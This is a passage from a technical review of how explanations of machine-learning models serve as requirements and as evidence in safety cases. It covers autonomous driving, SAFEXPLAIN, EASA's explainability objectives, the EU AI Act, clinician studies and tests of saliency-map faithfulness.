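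The few lines of code that switch off lane centring when the driver signals a turn apply every time the driver signals, including on occasions that nobody tested, but a million images of pedestrians cover only the occasions they show. Grouping the images by hazard does not extend that coverage. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a group of edge cases shows that developers represented and perhaps tested those cases, but gives no confidence that the network covers them completely.

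Researchers can sometimes prove mathematically that a network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly, a property called pointwise robustness. Such a proof covers a vast number of inputs, but they are all very close to an image the testers already had, and fog around a pedestrian would change the image much more. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that these proofs add only limited confidence, and that the slight changes they cover pose very little risk in practice for uses such as autonomous vehicles.

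Their main recommendation is to compensate with more tests that trace to the requirement. How much this helps depends on the requirement. If testers draw *n* independent cases at random from the conditions of use and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 300 tests without a failure support a rate below 1%, and a million support a rate below three in a million. This weakens the objection, because the bound is a general claim that covers untested cases, and it fits requirements that state an acceptable probability of failure, as the lane detector's do.

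The argument applies again when the acceptable probability is very small, as it is for the lane detector, because no manufacturer could drive long enough to confirm that probability. Bloomfield and colleagues consider even millions of miles of road testing impractical because of the cost and time. More tests also don't help with conditions that the sample left out.

Developers can instead narrow the requirement to state more clearly what the model can and cannot detect. The model then has fewer cases to handle, and the tests can cover them more densely. But the excluded cases still happen, so if the requirement for a lane detector applies only when the paint is visible, the car needs some other way to notice that snow has hidden the paint. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a narrower requirement may make the system less useful, and that developers must explain the new limits to users and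 to whoever is responsible for the risk.

Monitors and other safeguards can take over part of the requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest them mainly for cases where engineers cannot guarantee that a learned component will behave as originally required. They expect a monitor to improve the behaviour enough for deployment, though it may not handle every situation. Using a monitor addresses the general-case objection well when the monitor's own rules are general, like the rule about the gauge of a track. If the monitor is a network that learned to recognise unusual images, the objection applies to it too.

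Bloomfield and colleagues accept that such measures may reduce the impact of a defeater without removing it. The remaining impact is most serious where one missed detection can kill someone and no other component can intervene.

### What SAFEXPLAIN built

The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN worked on all of these problems together from October 2022 to September 2025. Its six partners, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, aimed to make deep learning acceptable in cars, trains and spacecraft. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results, the project originally aimed for explainable deep learning with "end-to-end traceability" that meets functional safety requirements and preserves high performance.

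The project's lifecycle is called AI-FSM, after functional safety management, the procedures companies already follow when developing safety-critical systems. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) presents the lifecycle as an annex to those procedures. It extends the V-model, in which engineers specify a system in increasing detail down one side of the V and test it against each level of specification up the other. The additions cover how developers prepare data, train the model and run it in service. For the tests, exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) describes how the system should work in specific situations in each of the three domains.

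Explanations were meant to enter throughout this process. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, the announcement of a webinar by the project, calls the approach "explainability by design" and proposes building explanation methods into the lifecycle from the outset. The components that CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes have a narrower purpose. They accompany each prediction with information about whether to trust it, based on three checks:

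- whether the input differs from the training data, for example when a dog appears before a system that learned to identify only people;
- whether the model can make reliable predictions even on inputs similar to its training data;
- whether the input contains enough information, which it may not if objects overlap.

A supervisor can use these checks to decide when to ignore the network, but they do not show why the network gave its answer. A lane detector that follows the guardrail could pass all three on an ordinary road, because the image would resemble the training data, the detector would have a good record on such images, and nothing would be hidden from view.

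The project also designed safety patterns, which are standard ways to arrange a learned component and the parts that protect it. CORDIS distinguishes three levels of reliance on machine learning. Applied to emergency braking, they might look like this:

| Role of the learned component | Example | What the safety case mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Provides additional safety-related information | Radar triggers the brakes, and the network labels the obstacle for the driver | The conventional braking function |
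| Intervenes in the management of safety | The network can request braking, and a supervisor checks the request | The network and the supervisor together |
| Implements the safety function | The network alone determines when to brake | The network |

The general-case objection becomes harder to answer further down the table, because less of the requirement rests on parts engineers can review. For the most critical uses, Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain* describes software that runs AI models redundantly and with deliberate differences, so that a single hardware fault or wrong prediction is less likely to cause a failure. This helps when the models make mistakes on different inputs, but if they all learned from data without wheelchair users, they may all miss the same wheelchair user.

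### What the three cases demonstrated

By March 2024 the partners had moved the car, rail and space cases onto their chosen computing hardware. They reported to CORDIS that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the lifecycle positively, but did not name those entities. They had also built a smaller example with the elements common to all three cases. In 2025 they presented a Core Demo with replaceable parts for inference, supervision and diagnosis.

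The most detailed public account of a result concerns a space case led by the software company AIKO. A spacecraft approaches another satellite, and a network estimates that satellite's position and orientation from greyscale images. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) says the AI in the Core Demo's version of this task influences decisions but does not determine them alone, which corresponds to the middle row of the table. In a live demonstration in 2025, the team simulated the approach and added sensor noise, delayed frames and disturbances to the model. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected all of these anomalies while a safety control module kept assessing whether docking was feasible.

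AIKO concludes that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality", but this demonstration is not enough to establish that. AIKO does not state how many anomalies the team injected. If there were ten independent ones, detecting all of them would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with diagnostics that miss a quarter of such anomalies. AIKO also gives no false-alarm rate, and diagnostics that raised the alarm constantly would have detected every anomaly too. Detecting a delayed frame also does not show that the system would notice when the network misjudges the satellite's position in a normal image.

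The public accounts of the car and train cases describe aims more than results. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a plan to detect people and obstacles on the track and near the doors of a fully autonomous train. In July 2025, insideHPC still described the Core Demo's use in assisted braking as "envisioned", and described its role in rail as finding anomalies in signalling or on-board diagnostics. The software SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released that October includes what the project calls "toy" examples from all three domains.

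AIKO writes that the project validated its tools in three real-world case studies, but gives no measurements from the car or the train to support this. To use the cases as evidence, an assessor would need to know what share of dangerous errors the supervision catches under realistic conditions, and how often it stops a vehicle that was operating safely.

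## Explanations as requirements and explanations as evidence

Suppose snow hides the lane markings and a lane-keeping car hands control back to the driver. The message "lane markings hidden" prompts the driver to look at the road, whereas a warning light alone may draw the driver's eyes to the dashboard. The manufacturer may therefore make this explanation a safety requirement. Long before any such handover, its engineers may have shown an assessor saliency maps, which drivers never see, as evidence that the network meets a different requirement, that it find the lane from the paint and not from guardrails.

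The message is an explanation that is itself required, whereas the maps are evidence for a requirement that does not mention explanations. These roles are easy to confuse because one explanation can serve both. For example, a heat map on a chest X-ray may guide a radiologist and also help persuade a regulator that the model relies on the lung region of the image.

### How the proof differs

A required explanation improves safety only if it changes what a person does. For a model that advises a clinician,

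P(clinician follows wrong advice) = P(advice is wrong) × P(clinician accepts it, given that it is wrong)

If the advice is wrong in 2% of cases and the requirement allows clinicians to follow wrong advice in at most 0.5% of cases, they must reject at least three-quarters of the wrong advice. Only a test with clinicians can show whether they do. The testers have to plant errors, because a clinician who reviewed 100 ordinary cases would see only about two. If the true rejection rate is 85%, the test needs a little over 100 planted errors, each judged by a different clinician, to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that clinicians reject at least three-quarters of wrong advice.

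The test also needs a comparison group without explanations, because clinicians catch some errors unaided. It must measure how often clinicians reject correct advice, since an explanation that made them distrust all advice would lead them to reject every planted error. Even a careful test may overestimate how much the explanation helps, because people who see many errors in an hour tend to stay more alert than they would on an ordinary ward.

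An explanation used as evidence does not need a user, but the inference from the maps to the requirement must be sound. That inference fails if the maps misrepresent what the network does, or if the engineers left out roads with guardrails. Asking a hundred assessors whether the maps convinced them would reveal neither fault. Likewise, proving that an explanation matches the model perfectly would not show that a driver can use it in three seconds.

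The two kinds of proof overlap in one respect, because a required explanation also has to be true enough for its purpose. The message "Lane markings hidden" is useful even though it leaves out nearly everything the network computed, but it misleads the driver if the real fault is a dirty camera. A user test with only correct explanations cannot show how much damage a wrong one would do.

### Right method, right context, right format

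*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents a reusable argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, that a model is interpretable enough for its use. In the top goal, developers fill in the model or system, what "interpretable" means for it, and the context. "Interpretable" can mean that people can follow how the system itself works, which Ward and Habli call transparency, or that an added method explains its decisions afterwards. Developers first have to state why they need interpretability, for example to investigate accidents.

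Three claims support the goal:

- **Right method:** the method provides the type of interpretation that the goal names, and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context:** the interpretation reaches the right people, in the place where they work, at the right time. A diagnostic tool may have to explain every prediction, while a car may only need to do so after an incident.
- **Right format:** the audience can understand it.

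This is mainly an argument about a required explanation. Its conclusion is that the system is interpretable, and the wider safety case still has to show which hazard interpretability reduces. But the claim about method also requires evidence about the model. Ward and Habli insist that user satisfaction is not enough, and they cite research in which explanations that closely matched a model still misled people. Such explanations may not capture cause and effect. Very different explanations may match the same model equally well, and a small change in the input may produce a very different explanation.

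Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease from eye scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map that labels the tissues. Another uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels. Ward and Habli fill in "interpretable" as transparency of the system's logic, and the context as retinal clinicians who see the map alongside each prediction. The method is the two-network structure, which resembles how clinicians identify the tissues and then make the diagnosis.

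The evidence at the bottom of the argument is the map and the system's structure, both parts of the design. This evidence supports the claim that clinicians receive the map when they need it, but does not show that having the map leads them to reject more wrong referrals. Ward and Habli write that the design increases clinicians' understanding and trust, but they offer no test of this with clinicians.

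### Is transparent logic faithful by definition?

Ward and Habli acknowledge that nobody has interpreted either network. They nevertheless call the method faithful "by definition", because the interpretation of the system's logic is that logic. Writing the system as two functions makes it easier to see what this covers. The mapping network *h* turns a scan *x* into a map *m*, and the diagnosis network *g* turns the map into a diagnosis *y*:

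*m* = *h*(*x*), *y* = *g*(*m*)

Two scans with the same map therefore receive the same diagnosis. This holds for every scan, including untested ones, which a set of saliency maps could not establish. Engineers can confirm it by inspecting the connections, as long as *g* receives only the map and clinicians see that same map. If *g* receives a probability for each tissue type but the screen shows only the most likely type, two maps that look identical could lead to different diagnoses.

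But the guarantee holds for any *h* and *g*, even networks filled with random numbers, so it cannot help an assessor tell a good diagnostic system from a bad one. A diagnosis network that ignored fluid in the retina and relied on an irrelevant patch of the map would have exactly the same logic.

The claim is therefore true only of how the networks connect. Ward and Habli's diagram also includes the stronger claim that the structure and the map "allow clinicians to understand decisions". To understand a decision, clinicians would need to know how *g* gets from the map to the diagnosis, but the system resembles their own practice only in the order of its steps. If the developers trained both networks together, *h* might even learn to pass signals through the map, such as a slight shift in a boundary, that affect the diagnosis but mean nothing to a clinician.

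The map can still be useful, because a clinician can compare it with the scan and spot mislabelled tissue. Suppose that of 100 wrong referrals, 60 result from a wrong map and 40 from a diagnosis network that misreads a correct one. A clinician who checked every map perfectly could catch the 60. In the other 40, the map would look right and might make the clinician more confident in a wrong referral.

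A stronger argument would replace the single claim about method with several claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis depends on the scan only through the map | A review of the design |
| The map labels the tissues correctly | Comparison with maps drawn by experts |
| The diagnosis network relies on the right tissues | Tests with edited maps, for example with the fluid removed |
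| Clinicians who see the map reject more wrong referrals | A controlled test with clinicians |

The retinal argument provides evidence for the top row alone, and "by definition" is a good answer only there.

### EASA's two audiences

In March 2024, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, published the second issue of a concept paper on what it may expect from companies before it approves their machine-learning systems. The paper divides explanations by who receives them. "Development and post-operational" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. "Operational" explainability is for end users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

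Section C.3.2 sets these objectives for the development and post-operational side. The applicant is the company that seeks approval.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs from an explanation |
| EXP-03 | Document the methods that meet those needs, for the model as a whole or for single outputs |
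| EXP-04 | Provide an indication of the level of confidence in the output |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain, outputs within their performance limits, and confidence within its specified level |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of this monitoring in the recorded data |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour after an operation, and provide a way to retrieve it |

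Only EXP-01 to EXP-03 directly concern information about why or how a model produced its output. The others cover confidence, monitoring and recording. Like SAFEXPLAIN's checks, they do not show what a network relies on.

Under EXP-02, explanations serve as evidence. EASA expects them to help strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. That claim covers every possible input, so the saliency maps that EASA lists among its methods under EXP-03 could not establish it alone. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects research to improve on it. It also requires assurance of the learning process first, because it considers explainability "impractical" without confidence in the system's performance.

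An explanation's audience does not determine which kind of proof it needs. Accident investigators belong to the development and post-operational group, but their need for records under EXP-09 is itself a requirement. An applicant could test whether it is met by staging a failure and asking investigators to reconstruct what happened from the recording.

Section C.4.1 contains the objectives for end users:

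| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Describe the need for explanation of each output that matters to the user's task |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Choose explanations that let the user assess whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 and EXP-14 | Fit the level of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise and trust, and let users adjust it where the system can be customised |
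| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Define when explanations appear, and give more detail on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Give users procedures for responding to the monitoring, and warn them of unsafe operating conditions in time to act |

EXP-12 comes closest to a requirement that testers could check by giving pilots good and bad suggestions. EASA proposes what the explanation might contain, including the goal of the action, the weight given to each factor and the sources of the data. But EASA does not set a minimum rate at which users must recognise bad suggestions, so the applicant would have to derive one from the hazard.

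The objectives can also conflict. In EASA's example for timing, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew beforehand, because the gear changes the aircraft's performance. When time is critical, however, EASA accepts that the explanation may come afterwards. A late explanation can help with the next decision or with an investigation, but it cannot help the crew stop the wrong action, so the safety case needs another safeguard for time-critical situations.

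Under EXP-17, an explanation for users depends on evidence about the model. EASA names five attributes of operational explainability: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It suggests ways to demonstrate all of them except validity. A company could test its cockpit display thoroughly with pilots and still have no agreed way to show that the explanations it displays are true.

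How much explanation users need depends on the system's authority. EASA asks for nothing beyond existing design rules when a system only improves what a person perceives, such as a display that highlights nearby aircraft. Users start to need explanations when a system supports their decisions. Fully autonomous flight has no end user, so there is no operational explanation. Engineers and authorities still need explanations of fully autonomous systems, because EASA expects the development objectives to apply at every level of automation.

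### The rules as of December 2026

None of these objectives is binding yet. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The public comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency had not yet responded to the comments and that a further proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

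EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, including operations where the user is remote or absent.

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Ryan describes a system already on show that raises this issue, a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options. The company says the assistant should make its reasoning traceable to crews and that the pilot remains the decision-maker. Whether this protects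 anyone depends on how often pilots reject bad options when they can see the reasoning.

The AI Act treats explanation mainly as a requirement. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Neither article sets a rate at which overseers must catch errors. Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness but does not require explanations as evidence of either.

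These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them:

| Type of system | How the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
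| AI safety components in aviation | Through aviation rules, which must take the duties into account |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A diagnostic model sold to a private clinic in July 2028 could therefore remain in use for years without meeting Article 13 or 14. For medical devices, the Commission may limit particular duties where existing sector law gives equivalent protection. It has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how to combine the two sets of rules.

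The European Union's omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The definition excludes systems intended only to assist users. A supplier might therefore argue that a cockpit decision aid only assists the pilot, even though a pilot who follows its bad advice could endanger the aircraft.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

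The largest direct test in hospital medicine had discouraging results. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) describes an experiment with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. Every clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, which for example treated an age of 80 or over as a sign of pneumonia. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps (saliency maps) of the X-rays.

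Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the benefit may be zero. Clinicians with heat maps still did clearly worse than with no AI, with a loss of between 4.9 and 13.2 points (95% confidence interval).

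A test of overall accuracy could hide this failure. If the model gave biased predictions in one case out of ten, the figures for clinicians with heat maps imply an average gain of about three points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1), even though clinicians would do worse on the biased cases than they would alone. A requirement that clinicians catch errors therefore needs a separate score for the cases where the model is wrong.

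The participants were answering a survey with no patient in front of them, so clinicians on a ward might check more carefully, or less carefully if they were busy. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) came closer to real conditions in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, where they tracked the eyes of 19 intensive care physicians making prescribing decisions in a hospital simulation suite. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. How useful they said the explanations were also did not correlate with how much they looked at them. With 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept a satisfaction questionnaire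 as proof that a required explanation works.

The type of explanation affects how people use AI advice, but not always in the way a safety case needs. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice, explained either by highlighting the relevant area of the image or by showing similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw highlighting were right in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those who saw similar images. When the advice was wrong, they were right in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases respectively. Highlighting therefore helped physicians more than similar images did to accept correct advice, but there was no sign that it helped them more to reject wrong advice. The study compared only these two kinds of explanation, so it does not show how physicians would have done with none.

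A perfectly faithful explanation can even make users worse at catching errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Participants who could see the formula were better at predicting its output, particularly when it had few inputs. But they were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The formula was transparent in Ward and Habli's full sense, with no opaque network inside, so the result shows that proving an explanation faithful does not prove that it helps users catch errors.

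Explanations did help in one set of experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and ignore explanations that save them no work. Solving mazes is very different from treating patients, but the idea fits the medical results, because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but the clinician still has to work out the diagnosis.

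If this account is right, the retinal map should help clinicians catch mislabelled tissue, since comparing a map with a scan takes less effort than making a diagnosis from scratch. It should help them much less in catching errors in the diagnosis network. Developers could test both predictions by planting errors of each kind and comparing clinicians who see the map with clinicians who see only the referral.

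## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

A saliency map that highlights the paint in a frame from the lane-keeping car may not show what the detector used. The detector may have relied on the guardrail, and the map may highlight the paint only because the method tends to highlight sharp edges.

### Faithful, plausible, stable and useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. If a lane detector relies on the guardrail rather than the lane paint, people would find a saliency map that highlights the paint more convincing, but only one that highlights the guardrail would be faithful.

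Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that evaluators should not use human judgement to measure faithfulness. Anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Scoring a map by its overlap with hand-labelled lane markings has the same problem, because it would penalise the map that reveals the guardrail.

An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, though researchers sometimes treat it as a sign of faithfulness, assuming that a model which gives similar answers to similar inputs reached them in a similar way. A method that returned the same picture for every frame would be perfectly stable but provide no information about the network. And if the network switches from using the paint to using the guardrail when a shadow falls across the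 road, a faithful explanation has to change too.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, yet none of the explanations would show how the model reached its answer. Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice therefore cannot establish that the explanations are faithful.

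Researchers cannot read a network's reasoning directly and compare it with an explanation, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary between tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

### Agreement with a simpler model

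LIME, a widely used method, explains one output by fitting a simple model, or surrogate, around a single input. To explain the output of a network *f* on a frame *x*, the software:

1. makes many altered copies *z* of the frame, for example by greying out random patches;
2. records the network's output *f*(*z*) for each copy;
3. gives each copy a weight π(*z*), which is larger for copies that resemble *x* more closely;
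4. finds the surrogate *g*, usually a weighted sum of a few patches, that minimises Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² plus a penalty for complexity.

The patch weights in *g* are the explanation. To test it, developers make new copies and measure how well *g* predicts the network's output on them:

R² = 1 − Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² / Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *f̄*]²

*f̄* is the network's weighted average output. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that *g* does no better than always predicting the average. Just counting agreements would be misleading, because if the network outputs "marking" for 95% of the copies, a surrogate that always outputs "marking" agrees with it 95% of the time.

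A high R² shows that the surrogate predicts the network's output on copies of this kind, but the two may still use different inputs. Suppose the paint and the guardrail fall in the same patch, so that every copy hides both or neither. If the network used only the guardrail and the surrogate used only the paint, their outputs would still match on every copy. Developers can detect the difference only by hiding the paint and the guardrail separately.

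In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to rank the factors associated with changes in a driving model's planned path. The predictions behind this ranking had an R² of only 0.119 on test data, so they accounted for about 12% of the variation in those changes. An exact SHAP explanation of these predictions could still give an assessor little information about the driving model. Priyadershi and colleagues also point out that even a faithful ranking cannot express a chain of cause and effect.

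### Removing the inputs ranked highest

If a saliency map has found the pixels that matter, removing them should change the output quickly. In the deletion test, testers replace the highest-ranked pixels with something uninformative, such as grey, then the next highest, and so on until nothing of the image is left. If *x*ₖ is the image after *k* of *K* steps and *p* is the probability that the network gives to its original answer, the score is approximately

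Deletion = [*p*(*x*₀) + *p*(*x*₁) + … + *p*(*x*ₖ) + … + *p*(*x*_K)] / (*K* + 1)

A lower score is better because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an image with no content and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) runs both tests in 100 steps and replaces pixels with the average colour of the training images. It also checks whether the sizes of the scores are right, and not only their order. For 100 random sets *S*, each containing about 5% of the input values, it calculates the correlation between

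Σ φᵢ over all *i* in *S*  and  *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* replaced)

where φᵢ is the score of input *i*. A correlation near 1 means that sets with higher total scores cause larger drops in the output.

The results of all these tests depend on what replaces an input, even for a very simple model. In the model *f* = 3*a* + *b* with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, replacing *a* with zero lowers the output by 3 and replacing *b* with zero lowers it by 5, so *b* matters more. If testers instead add a random number between 0 and 1 to an input, the output changes by an average of 1.5 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so *a* matters more.

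Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, the explanation method with the best deletion score depends on what replaces the deleted inputs. When the replacement is zero, methods such as multiplying each input by its gradient (how fast the output changes with that input) score best. When the replacement is uniform noise, methods based on the gradient alone score best. The team also ranked more than 15 methods on a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that the order depended heavily on the replacement. A developer could therefore pick the replacement that favours a preferred method.

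Insertion gave steadier rankings across 11 replacements for the removed pixels, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the images are still very unlike the training data. How a network responds to a few pixels on a grey background may reveal little about how it responds to roads. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the pixels' information and kept the images similar to the training data. They propose a replacement calculated from the network itself, which improves this trade-off.

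Good scores also mean less once developers optimise for them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the insertion score minus the deletion score. Because these scores are sensitive to the settings, the paper evaluates methods with two kinds of replacement. An assessor could also ask for a test with a replacement that the developers did not use for tuning.

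Removal tests can also miss a feature that the model relies on, which matters for safety. Suppose the detector reports a lane boundary whenever a frame contains either paint or a guardrail. In a frame with both, hiding either one alone does not change the output. Testers who hide one at a time would conclude that the detector does not use the guardrail. But where the paint has worn away, the output would depend on the guardrail alone. To detect this dependence, testers must also hide the guardrail in frames where the paint is missing.

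### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, were concerned that some methods mostly redraw the image. They found that an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any trained model, produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps. Their test destroys what the network has learned and checks whether the map changes:

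1. Compute the map *E*(*x*; θ) for the trained network, where θ stands for its weights.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then those in the next layer, and continue down to the input.
3. After each layer, compute the new map *E*(*x*; θ′) and measure how similar it is to the original.

A method passes if the similarity falls sharply. If it stays high, the map cannot show much of what the network learned. A second version of the test compares the trained network with one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

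Passing rules out only one fault, that the map ignores the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that meaningless maps can pass with excellent scores. A common measure of similarity between two maps *A* and *B*, called SSIM, compares them patch by patch:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

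The μ terms are the average values in each patch, the σ² terms are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If a method draws fresh random noise each time, the covariance averages zero and the second fraction is close to zero. The maps then look different before and after randomisation, as the test requires, even though neither contains any information about the network.

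Failing the randomisation test does not prove that a method is unfaithful either. When testers randomise only the layers nearest the output, the earlier layers still work as before. If those layers do not respond to the sky in an image, the later layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must leave the sky blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues conclude that a faithful method's maps should stay somewhat similar, and that adding noise could improve the method's score while making it less faithful.

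### Conflicting verdicts on the same method

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works back from the output to the image. Three teams compared it with the plain gradient and reached different verdicts:

| Test | Guided Backpropagation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, standard image tasks (Adebayo and colleagues) | Fails | Passes |
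| Random weights, specially built tasks (Yona and Greenfeld) | Passes | Passes |
| Blurring of important regions (Binder and colleagues) | Clearly better | Clearly worse |

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suspected that the standard tasks caused the first result. Most images in those tasks contain one centred object, so even a network with random weights may respond to it, which would be a legitimate reason for its map to look like the trained network's. They built tasks in which they knew what the map should show. In one, each image combined two photographs, and only one of them determined the label. Both methods highlighted that photograph for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for networks without that training.

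Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave conflicting results in one experiment. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the sign of each score, the maps still resembled the originals after several layers were randomised, but with the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

These conflicts are a good reason to choose a test that fits the claim, rather than accept a method because it passed a test elsewhere. Developers who want to claim that their detector does not rely on guardrails could adapt Yona and Greenfeld's approach by training a second detector on images whose labels depend on the guardrail, then checking whether the explanation method reveals this dependence. If the method misses it, the method is unsuitable for the claim. Even if the method finds it, it could still miss a weaker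 dependence in the real detector.

Attribution methods also disagree with each other. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, because each defines importance differently, and they want researchers to report those definitions.

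For a safety case, though, one definition may clearly fit the claim better than another. Suppose half of all frames contain a guardrail, the paint is visible in exactly those frames, and the network outputs 1 if it sees a guardrail and 0 if it does not. SHAP has to determine what the output would be if only the paint were known. One version averages over real frames with paint. These all contain guardrails, so the answer is 1. The other keeps the paint but draws the guardrail at random from all frames, so the answer is 0.5. For a frame that contains both, the resulting scores are:

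| How SHAP treats the unknown input | Paint | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Uses real frames that match the known input | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Draws it independently | 0 | 0.5 |

The scores in the top row show that paint helps to predict the output, but only those in the bottom row show that the detector does not use paint. A developer who reported only the top row could wrongly convince an assessor that the detector relies partly on paint.

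### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that explanations added after training must be partly wrong. The argument runs as follows:

1. Such an explanation is a separate, simpler account of a model that is too complex to read.
2. If the account matched the model on every input, developers could use the account and discard the model.
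3. They cannot do this, so the account must differ from the model on some inputs.
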